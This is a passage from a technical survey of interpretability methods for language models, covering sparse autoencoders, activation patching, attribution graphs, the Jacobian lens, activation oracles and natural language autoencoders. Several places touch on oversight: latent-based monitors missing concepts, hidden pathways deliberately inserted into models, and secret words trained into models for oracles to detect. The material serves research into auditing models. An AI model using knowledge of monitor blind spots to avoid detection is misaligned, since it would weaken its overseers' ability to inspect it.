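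Real features are not independent random directions, so these percentages may not carry over to language models. They do show that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions. TopK's success may also depend on knowing how many features are active, which nobody knows for a real model. In a different artificial test described by Lamsiyah and colleagues, TopK recovered 98.4% of the features with k set to 20 and 23.4% with k set to 50.

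### Training the same dictionary twice

If an SAE finds the network's own units, training it again from a different random start should find them again. But Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, though other researchers have found the directions in TopK dictionaries to be fairly stable. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) argue in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that activation strengths should be compared as well as directions. They call an SAE identifiable if, with unlimited data, separate training runs would give nearly the same directions and activation strengths, apart from the order and sign of the latents.

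They prove that the strengths can differ even when the directions are identical. A small example shows how. Take the directions

d₁ = (1, 0)

d₂ = (0, 1)

d₃ = (0.6, 0.8)

and let the activation be x = (1, 1). Then

x = d₁ + d₂ = 0.25d₁ + 1.25d₃

Both versions are exact and use two latents, so neither the reconstruction error nor a limit of two active latents favors either version. But a researcher would conclude from the first that the concept behind d₂ is present, and from the second that it is absent.

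A condition from signal processing, the restricted isometry property, rules this out. If z is the list of strengths and D is the matrix whose columns are the directions, it requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some small δ, whenever z has few nonzero entries. In the example, the strengths in the two versions differ by z = (0.75, 1, −1.25), which has a squared length of 3.125. But Dz is zero because both versions give the same x, so the condition fails for any δ below 1.

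A real dictionary has far too many combinations of latents to check, so Nelson and colleagues require the condition only for the latents active on any two inputs that actually occur. They show that the dictionary and the strengths are then nearly identifiable if reconstruction is accurate, the data are plentiful and the latents appear in varied enough combinations. If two latents always appeared together, for instance, it would be impossible to separate them using the data. A modified TopK SAE based on this analysis, which allows negative strengths among other changes, was more stable than the standard version and reconstructed activations more accurately.

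A dictionary that appears on every training run could still be wrong, because the same training objective may produce the same distortion each time. Sparse training has a known tendency to distort general latents.

### Splitting and absorption

Splitting divides one concept among several latents, as with base64, while absorption occurs when a specialized latent takes over part of a broader latent's role, as with the comma latent. The first letters of words, which David Chanin and colleagues studied in 2024, are a good test case for both because anyone can check the right answer.

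A small dictionary might have one latent for words that begin with S, while a larger one might have separate latents for a capital S and a lowercase s. This is called splitting, and it does little harm because each latent has a clear meaning and together they cover the original concept.

Suppose the word "short" gets its own latent, which absorbs the first letter, so the general S latent does not activate on "short". If a text contains 1,000 words beginning with S, and 150 of them have latents that absorb the first letter, the general latent misses 15% of them. All its strongest examples still fit the description "words beginning with S", so reading them would not reveal the gaps. A monitor that relied on such a latent could miss the property it was meant to detect, which is why Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against treating an inactive latent as proof that information is absent.

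Absorption also complicates the choice of dictionary size. A larger dictionary can change what general latents respond to as well as add detail, because each new specialized latent can create another exception to a general one. As a result, latents with the same description may respond to different words in dictionaries of different sizes. Patrick Leask and colleagues stated their conclusion in the title of a 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

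### Exploring data and finding unexpected concepts

Most of these comparisons start with a concept that people have already defined, which favors methods that can learn from labels. The case for SAEs is stronger when nobody knows what to look for. In their experiment on harmful requests, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They corrected this and other differences in formatting before training the probes. The SAE therefore helped clean the data behind the linear probe's near-perfect result. This kind of check examines the data, so it can use an SAE trained on a different model.

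Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, a latent active on periods led them to discover that the ChatGPT texts ended with a period more often. Another latent led them to ungrammatical sentences that a standard grammar dataset had labeled as correct. They later found that an ordinary linear probe could reveal both problems. For the punctuation, they ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looked at where it scored highest. Smith and colleagues think a probe might have revealed their problem too, but they are not sure they would have noticed it without the SAE. A dictionary also gives researchers many latents to inspect separately, while a probe gives them a single direction that may mix several patterns.

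Marks sees more promise in using latents to remove an unwanted influence when no labels isolate it. In a test on short biographies, he and his colleagues removed the influence of gender from a classifier by picking out gender-related latents and switching them off. They didn't need examples in which gender varied independently of what the classifier was supposed to predict. Marks later acknowledged that deleting gendered words also works well here, so the task was easier than he had thought. This made him less confident that the approach would work on harder tasks, but he still thinks that in principle it could solve a problem that almost no other technique can.

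The negative results led the DeepMind team to put less effort into improving SAEs, though the team still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating unexplained behavior. Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey concludes that a latent may be useful for controlling a model even if the explanation of what the latent does is wrong. They ask researchers who make claims about the model's own computation to intervene on the latent, control for reconstruction error and test whether another pathway could have produced the behavior.

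## Changing activations and tracing the effects

To test whether a network uses the information in its activations, researchers run it on a prompt, change an activation partway through and let the later layers continue from the changed value. The weights, the prompt and everything computed before the change stay the same, so any difference in the output is due to the change.

Ablation removes an activation. The simplest version sets it to zero, but later layers may rely on its usual value, so zeroing it can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the information under study. Mean ablation instead replaces the activation with its average over a set of reference prompts, which removes only what varies between those prompts. Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a different prompt. Steering adds a direction to the activations or amplifies one already there.

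### One patch, step by step

Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the name that appears only once. Researchers call this task indirect object identification, and they usually measure it by the logit difference:

LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

A logit is a token's score before softmax. A logit difference of 3.5 makes "Mary" e^3.5, or about 33, times as probable as "John".

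The second prompt for the patch is the same sentence with the first two names swapped: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is still "Mary". The researcher runs this prompt and saves the residual stream vector at the last token after layer 8, then runs the original prompt and overwrites the vector at the same place with the saved one. The activations at all earlier tokens still come from the original prompt.

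If the vector only held the answer, the patch would do nothing, because both prompts have the same answer. But when Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, made such patches in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019, the logit difference fell by 123.6% on average. If it started at 3.5, a fall of that size would give

3.5 × (1 − 1.236) ≈ −0.83

so "John" would be about 2.3 times as probable as "Mary". The vector must therefore contain information about position. In the swapped prompt, the repeated name comes first, so the patched vector makes later heads attend less to the first name. In the original prompt, that name is Mary.

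### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had already worked out much of how GPT-2 small does this task. They worked backwards from the model's output with path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen connections, such as its direct contribution to the final logits. They took replacement activations from prompts with three unrelated names, because averages over the original prompts would have kept the information that one name is repeated, which the model needs for the task.

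The circuit they found has 26 attention heads in seven groups. At the second "John", some heads detect the repetition and record where the name first appeared. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 carry this information to the last token, where it reduces later heads' attention to John. The "name mover" heads in layers 9 and 10 then attend mostly to Mary and raise that name's logit. Two other heads lower it, and Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the loss from confident mistakes.

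To test the circuit, they ablated every head outside it. The average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. But a simpler circuit matched the model about as well, even though it lacked a group of backup heads and the heads that lower the right name's logit. So a circuit can pass this test while leaving out parts that the model uses.

They therefore added a test of completeness. Let F be the average logit difference, M the whole model, C the circuit and K any set of heads in the circuit. Then

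incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the task, and a researcher finds only one. That circuit performs perfectly by itself. But if the researcher removes it, the model still works because it has the second circuit, while the proposed explanation has no components left to perform the task. This difference makes the incompleteness large.

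For the 26-head circuit, incompleteness was small when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the worst sets, they found some with scores of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole logit difference, so the account was clearly missing something. It also didn't explain the MLPs, although the model couldn't do the task without those after the first layer.

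The circuit helped predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. After Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%.

Makelov and colleagues later found a single direction in the residual stream that carries the position information, and patching it alone flipped 74.8% of answers. Other researchers found that small changes in how the ablation is done can greatly change scores such as the 87%. The logit difference also leaves out every word except the two names. GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gives it an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses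 the same task to study the model's errors, reports an accuracy of 79.7%.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Finding the indirect-object circuit took a lot of manual work for one narrow task, and the circuit's units were whole attention heads. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more general method whose units are the latents of a sparse dictionary. An ordinary SAE is not ideal for this because it rebuilds an activation without showing how the network computed it. A transcoder is a sparse model trained to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so its latents can stand in for the layer's neurons.

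In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For layer k,

a(k) = JumpReLU(E(k) x(k))

ŷ(k) = D(1→k) a(1) + D(2→k) a(2) + … + D(k→k) a(k)

Here x(k) is the residual stream, a(k) is the list of latent activations, and ŷ(k) is the predicted MLP output. E(k) is the encoder matrix, and D(j→k) holds the directions that layer j's latents write to layer k. Training minimizes the prediction error over all layers plus a penalty for active latents. One latent can replace similar latents in every layer, so the resulting circuits have fewer steps.

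Substituting these predictions for all the MLP outputs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model and a transcoder with 10 million latents, the replacement's top next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest cases.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues also add back whatever the transcoder got wrong as "error nodes", which have no inputs and no interpretation. They freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values in the original model. The output matches the original model's exactly only because of these corrections, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right.

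Freezing these values makes the effect of one latent on another linear. Each connection in the resulting attribution graph is the source's activation times a weight, and a latent's input is the sum of its incoming connections. Suppose a latent for Texas receives input from a Dallas latent with activation 4 and weight 0.5, a "state" latent with activation 2 and weight 0.25, and an error node that contributes 0.3. Its total input is 2 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 2.8, and the Dallas latent contributes 2 of that.

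Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning keeps the nodes and connections that most influence the output, typically cutting the number of nodes to a tenth while losing about 20% of the explained behavior. Researchers then group related latents by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model outputs "Austin". It could do this through a memorized link between the two cities or by first identifying the state as Texas. The graph contained both a direct path from Dallas to Austin and a path through a group of Texas latents.

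The researchers tested this in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but had little effect on a group of latents that promotes the names of capitals. When the researchers instead suppressed the Texas latents and activated California latents found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Their procedure holds some earlier activations at set values, so some of the effects on other latents are guaranteed to agree with the graph. The changed answer is better evidence because it isn't guaranteed.

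Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. Some failures come from freezing attention. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier mention, but not why the model attended to it. The indirect-object circuit mostly computes where to attend, so an attribution graph would miss the most important part. In another failure, on a disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to those words.

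A graph can also describe a mechanism that the original model doesn't use. Ameisen and colleagues compared the predicted influence of one latent on another with the effect of ablating the first, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change in the original model and in the replacement with its error nodes, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged substantially over more layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of steps than for long ones.

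### What a successful intervention shows

A successful intervention shows that a change is enough to produce an effect on the prompts tested. For example, replacing the latents for Texas with those for California changes the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento. This doesn't show that the model uses the same latents whenever Texas matters, or that it has no other way to reach the answer. The change may even work through a process that never happens on ordinary inputs.

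Ablation can also understate how much a component matters. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which normally did little of this work, took over. Wang and colleagues found these backup heads by repeating the path patching after the ablation. They suspect that the model learned this redundancy because its training randomly switched off parts of the network.

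Interventions can also produce activations that the network would never compute on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with activations that always lie within a circle. If the circle has radius 1 and two prompts give (1, 0) and (0, 1), patching the first entry of the first activation into the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found that several common methods produce such divergent activations, and they note that some experiments multiply activations by as much as 15. The divergence is harmless if it has no effect on later layers, but it can activate a pathway that ordinary inputs never use.

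### The patching illusion

Makelov and colleagues built a three-neuron network that shows how a patch can do this. The network copies its input x to its output y:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only the third neuron both varies with the input and affects the output. The first varies but can't affect the output, and the second could affect it but is always 0. An input of 1 gives h = (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching the third neuron from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, the same as in the second run.

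We now patch along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which ignores the third neuron. The two activation vectors differ by 4/√2 along v, so the patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0). This gives activations of (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch works just as well, but only because variation in the first neuron causes it to switch on the second.

They found a similar effect in GPT-2 small using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired answer. The table shows patches at layer 8 between prompts with the two names in opposite orders.

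| Patched activation | Average fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model give the right answer, but patching one direction in the same MLP cut the logit difference almost in half. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero.

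In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that these are real facts about distributed representations, not illusions. They argue that even the third neuron in the toy network would fail the test of removing the ignored part. Removing that part from the neuron's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching with this gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

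But this calculation leaves the remaining vector shorter than 1, and patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1. Rescaling it gives the activations (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. The same is true for the supposedly illusory direction, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works.

They also object that a patch that flips only 4.2% of answers doesn't identify any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components may contribute to the answer, so one that halves the logit difference is still important. The best evidence for Makelov and colleagues' position is that patching the whole MLP with activations the model computes on the other prompt doesn't move the answer toward "John". The trained direction has its effect only when it is patched without the rest of those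 activations.

It is harder to measure how often this happens in practice, because nobody knows the true mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers didn't change, but an unusual activation could switch them on. The researchers then turned the pathways off again to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

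On a task of choosing "he" or "she", identifying those interventions by how far their activations were from the nearest normal one was worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46. Liu and Chen did better by restricting later neurons to their normal ranges and checking whether the effect survived. This method scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When only the combination of neuron values was unusual, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models.

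In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. The figure was about 30% in one search on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, but that search deliberately excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The illusion may therefore be rare in ordinary experiments, but checking neuron ranges can miss pathways that keep every neuron within its normal range.

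### Fitting any algorithm to a network

Distributed alignment search can also test whether a network implements a whole algorithm. Researchers train a map that matches parts of the activations to the algorithm's variables. They then swap a variable's value between two inputs, in both the algorithm and the network, and count how often the outputs agree. The map is usually linear, though the definition doesn't require this.

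*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without such a restriction, almost any algorithm fits any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer preserves all the information about the input, that some activation at each layer can produce each output, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps. Under these conditions, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and select an activation that produces that answer, so the map performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

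Their experiments show that this can happen with maps learned from data. On the indirect-object task, non-linear maps reached 100% agreement on new examples for Pythia models with random weights, even though those models can't do the task. A powerful probe poses a similar problem when it learns the task itself. The proof doesn't guarantee that a map can be learned or will work on new inputs. On a different task, one of the algorithms stayed near 50% agreement even with non-linear maps.

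Linear maps came close to perfect agreement only in the fully trained model, so their success is more informative. But a search restricted to linear maps will miss variables that the network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be.

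## Turning activations into words

An intervention can test whether an activation matters, but a researcher first needs some idea of what the activation represents. Some methods suggest this in words. A lens turns an activation into a ranked list of tokens, and a verbalizer, a language model trained to describe activations, turns it into sentences. Both outputs are easy to read, but they can be plausible and still be wrong.

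### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, from 2020, applies the model's unembedding to the residual stream of an earlier layer instead of the last one, as if the layers in between did not exist. The logit lens and its successors all have roughly the form

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A h))

where h is the residual stream after some layer, W_U is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's final rescaling step, and A is a matrix that takes the place of the remaining layers. In the logit lens, A is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged. By applying the lens after every layer, a researcher can see how deep in the network the eventual answer reaches the top of the list.

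This works fairly well in late layers, because the remaining layers add little to the residual stream. In early layers, the direction that represents a concept may differ from the direction that makes the model output the corresponding word, so the top tokens often mean nothing.

The tuned lens, from 2023, trains a separate A for each layer so that the result matches the model's final output. This corrects for the change of directions, but *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer. For example, to complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider before it can output "8". A map trained to predict the output does best by translating the spider activation directly into "8", which hides the intermediate step.

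### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. It calculates A from the model's own response to small changes. Suppose someone adds a tiny amount to one entry of the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the later layers and alters the final residual stream at position t and at later positions. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects: each entry is the change in one number of the final vector per unit of change in one number of the earlier vector. The lens uses an average,

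J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onward, and 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. The readout is then

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The averaging separates what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say from how the model uses it in one prompt. Suppose a small push along the spider direction changes three token scores as follows.

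| What the prompt asks for | "spider" | "8" | "flies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Diet | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Name of the animal | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The Jacobian from the first prompt alone would label the direction "8", and the one from the second would label it "flies", but the average puts "spider" first. Averaging over a thousand varied prompts shrinks the effects specific to one question much further.

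Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues call this direction a J-lens vector. Once someone has computed J_ℓ for a model, reading an activation takes little more than one matrix multiplication.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lists were mostly noise in the first third of the layers. In the middle layers they often named concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output, and in the last few layers they switched to the next token. For example, the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lists contained "arithmetic", then "nine" in later layers and "seven" in layers after that. The researchers could not tell whether the early lists were noisy because those layers contain nothing that the model could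 put into words, or because the averaged Jacobian is too crude an approximation over so many layers.

### J-space and the swap experiments

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so mixtures of J-lens vectors can produce almost any activation. To define a smaller set, Gurnee and colleagues use sparsity. The J-space contains every vector of the form

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k

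where each v is a J-lens vector, no c is negative, and k is small, usually at most 25. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest vector of this form. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, so most of what the model computes lies outside it.

To test whether the model uses these vectors, the researchers exchanged one concept for another. If c_s and c_a are the amounts of the spider and ant vectors in an activation, the swap is

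h′ = h + (c_s − c_a)(v_ant − v_spider)

With c_s = 3 and c_a = 0.5, this subtracts 2.5 times the spider vector and adds 2.5 times the ant vector. Everything perpendicular to the two vectors stays the same. On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, the swap changed the model's answer from "8" to "6".

Across 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate concept, swapping that concept for a random alternative produced the answer matching the alternative in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer itself, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the spider vector didn't work only by carrying some of the answer "8", because then both kinds of swap should have worked at the same layers.

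A second experiment started from directions found without the lens. For an intermediate such as China, the researchers averaged the activations on prompts that imply China and subtracted the average over all the intermediates. They split this direction into its J-space component, which carried only 10% to 15% of its variance, and the remainder. Over 90 questions, swapping the J-space component changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, swapping the remainder worked only 6% of the time. This is the best evidence that the J-space matters for more than the lens's own readouts, because the starting direction did not come from the lens.

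The lens can also show the order of steps in a calculation. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answers 49. At the last token, 21 reached the top of the list about 71% of the way through the model, 42 did so about 8% later, and 49 only in the final layers.

The model can use the same vector for several purposes. Replacing the vector for France with another country's changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 swaps succeeded, and 101 did at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the vectors for their tokens.

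Other computations seem to bypass the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped Spanish for French in the J-space. The model then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was near the top of the lens's lists in every case, so a word can appear there without affecting the task.

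To suppress the J-space more broadly, they removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position across a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was likely to output next. The heaviest version reduced accuracy on the questions with an unspoken step to near zero. Performance on translation, summarization and sonnet writing fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5, while performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a text barely changed. Performance on math problems dropped much less when the model could write out its steps, probably because it had less to keep track of internally.

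The paper's title refers to a theory of human consciousness. In the collection *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), the neuroscientists behind that theory find close parallels but also important differences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

### What the Jacobian lens misses

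Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote in one of the invited commentaries that he was persuaded the model stores intermediate results that many later parts can use. But he distinguishes the variables in a computation from the algorithm that produces them. The lens can show 21, 42 and 49 in order, but not which heads and neurons did the addition and multiplication.

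The lens also covers only concepts that have a single token. Many models split numbers into digits, so "twenty-two" would have no vector of its own even if the model represents it as one concept. Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and to list others that aren't there, because an average over general text can give only a rough direction. These errors probably matter more when researchers change activations than when they read them, because removing an imprecise vector leaves some of the concept behind, and adding one adds its error too. Nanda therefore considers the lens more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

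Nanda's team reproduced some of the results on Qwen 3.6 27B using only 25 short prompts. But on some questions, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the evidence for a separate intermediate step was less clear than in Claude. The team also found that after an ambiguous line such as "the drummer boy marched in line," and a line break, the lists contained Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean", and shortly afterward "song" or "poem". Suppressing those tokens made the model worse at identifying the kind of text it was reading. This result is preliminary, but it suggests that the choice of vocabulary limits what a lens can find, since a single Chinese token can express what takes several tokens in English.

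Much of the Jacobian lens's improvement over the logit lens comes from including later positions. According to Nanda, versions limited to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens on the paper's tests. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the largest Jacobians link nearby positions or involve a few particular positions, and proposes discarding the rest as noise. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that on open models the lens is better than other linear methods at finding features that persist across tokens and affect the output. This may explain why the lens is good at finding the topic of a calculation and poor at finding brief, local bookkeeping.

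*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes activations with phrases instead of single tokens. The method uses the source text and a likely first token to propose phrases, derives a direction from the text of each phrase, and compares that direction with the activation. It can only rank the phrases it has proposed.

### Models that answer questions about activations

A language model can describe an activation in sentences as well as list words for it. Patchscopes, an early method, inserts an activation into a separate prompt in place of one token and lets the model continue. The prompt might ask the model to explain the inserted item. One problem is that the model normally receives token embeddings at that point, and an activation from a middle layer is unlike anything it has processed there.

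LatentQA solves this by training the model on activations paired with questions and answers. In an example from Barez and colleagues, the activation comes from the end of an instruction to "evoke a brief sense of triumphant hubris". The model receives the activation and a question about how the assistant writes its responses, but not the instruction. The correct answer describes a sense of self-assured victory.

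*Activation Oracles* (2025) extended this to more kinds of training data. An oracle's prompt contains the layer number, a placeholder for each activation, and a question of any kind in ordinary language. The training tasks include classifying texts, answering questions about system prompts, and predicting the tokens before or after the activation. In the tests, the oracle has to report information absent from the text, such as a secret word that researchers have trained into a model.

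Oracles are flexible, but they give an answer whether or not the activation contains one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by ten percentage points. When they asked about a reply to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced an unrelated, made-up story about memorable brand names. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the opposite failure, where a fine-tuned oracle doesn't report a concept that the activation contains.

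Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training data and supplied more layers, which made oracles more pleasant to use but only slightly more capable. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, looked for a way to tell when an oracle is guessing. For free-text answers, the best measure was how often twenty sampled answers agreed. If 16 of the 20 name the same secret word, that answer deserves more confidence than one that appears three times. An oracle could still repeat the same mistake, so the measure needs to be calibrated against known answers.

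A more basic problem is that an oracle may reconstruct the prompt from the activation and then answer from the prompt. Its answers may be correct without revealing anything the original model worked out for itself. Barez and colleagues report that such shortcuts are common in existing verbalizers.

### Natural language autoencoders

All these oracles need training examples with known answers, but researchers mostly want to ask questions about activations that they can't already answer. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that doesn't need known answers, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA translates an activation into text and then translates the text back into an activation. Like an SAE, it is trained to make the result close to the original, but its intermediate code is a passage of English instead of a list of latent strengths.

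An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with the activation inserted in place of one token, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It predicts the activation from the description, without access to the original text.

Starting directly from copies doesn't work because the verbalizer at first produces nonsense when given an activation. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarize the information a language model would need to continue them. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After this initial training, the two parts together explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

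Then reinforcement learning begins. The verbalizer writes several descriptions z of the same activation h, and each receives the reward

r = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

where ĥ(z) is the reconstructor's prediction. Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8), and two descriptions lead to the predictions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The squared errors are 0.8 and 0.4, so training makes the second description more likely and the first less likely. At the same time, ordinary supervised training improves the reconstructor's predictions from the new descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from the readable style it learned at the start.

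Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. By the end of training, the NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance. To test the descriptions, the researchers had a language model answer questions using only what the NLAs had written. Scores on the five kinds of test improved during training for all three models, though sometimes only a little. For Opus 4.6, for example, accuracy at classifying properties of the text rose from 83% to 86%. A language model with the full text would probably do well on all these tests, so they measure whether the descriptions improve, but not whether an NLA finds anything that a reader would miss.

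The researchers also used the reconstructor to steer the model by editing descriptions. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. At a high enough strength, the model stopped using "rabbit" as its rhyme and often chose "mouse" or "house" instead. But this worked only about half the time, and replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

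In another test, the system prompt said even numbers would be rewarded, while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made the model more likely to answer with an odd number. This is better evidence than the rhyme test because the edited words did not name the output. Still, the behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

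NLAs also require a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 graphics processors, and an NLA generates hundreds of tokens for each activation. Running an NLA on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Anthropic nevertheless uses NLAs in audits before releasing models.

### Whether a fluent description is true

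A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a false description can also contain enough information. For example, a verbalizer might mention King Jungjong whenever a text concerns Korean court history, whether or not the king appears in it. The reconstructor could learn that "Jungjong" means Korean court history and predict the right activation. The description would earn a high reward but mislead anyone who took it literally.

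Something like this seems to happen. The Opus 4.6 NLA wrongly described a text about Korean historical records as citing a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a stranger example. The source text said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the NLA's description gave the person's real name as both Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell. "Ellzell" ends like "Grizzell", so the invented name may still have helped the reconstructor.

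Lek and colleagues tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One language model used their descriptions to identify properties of the source text and to pick its true continuation from ten options. A second model compared each claim in the descriptions with the source text. The figures are percentages.

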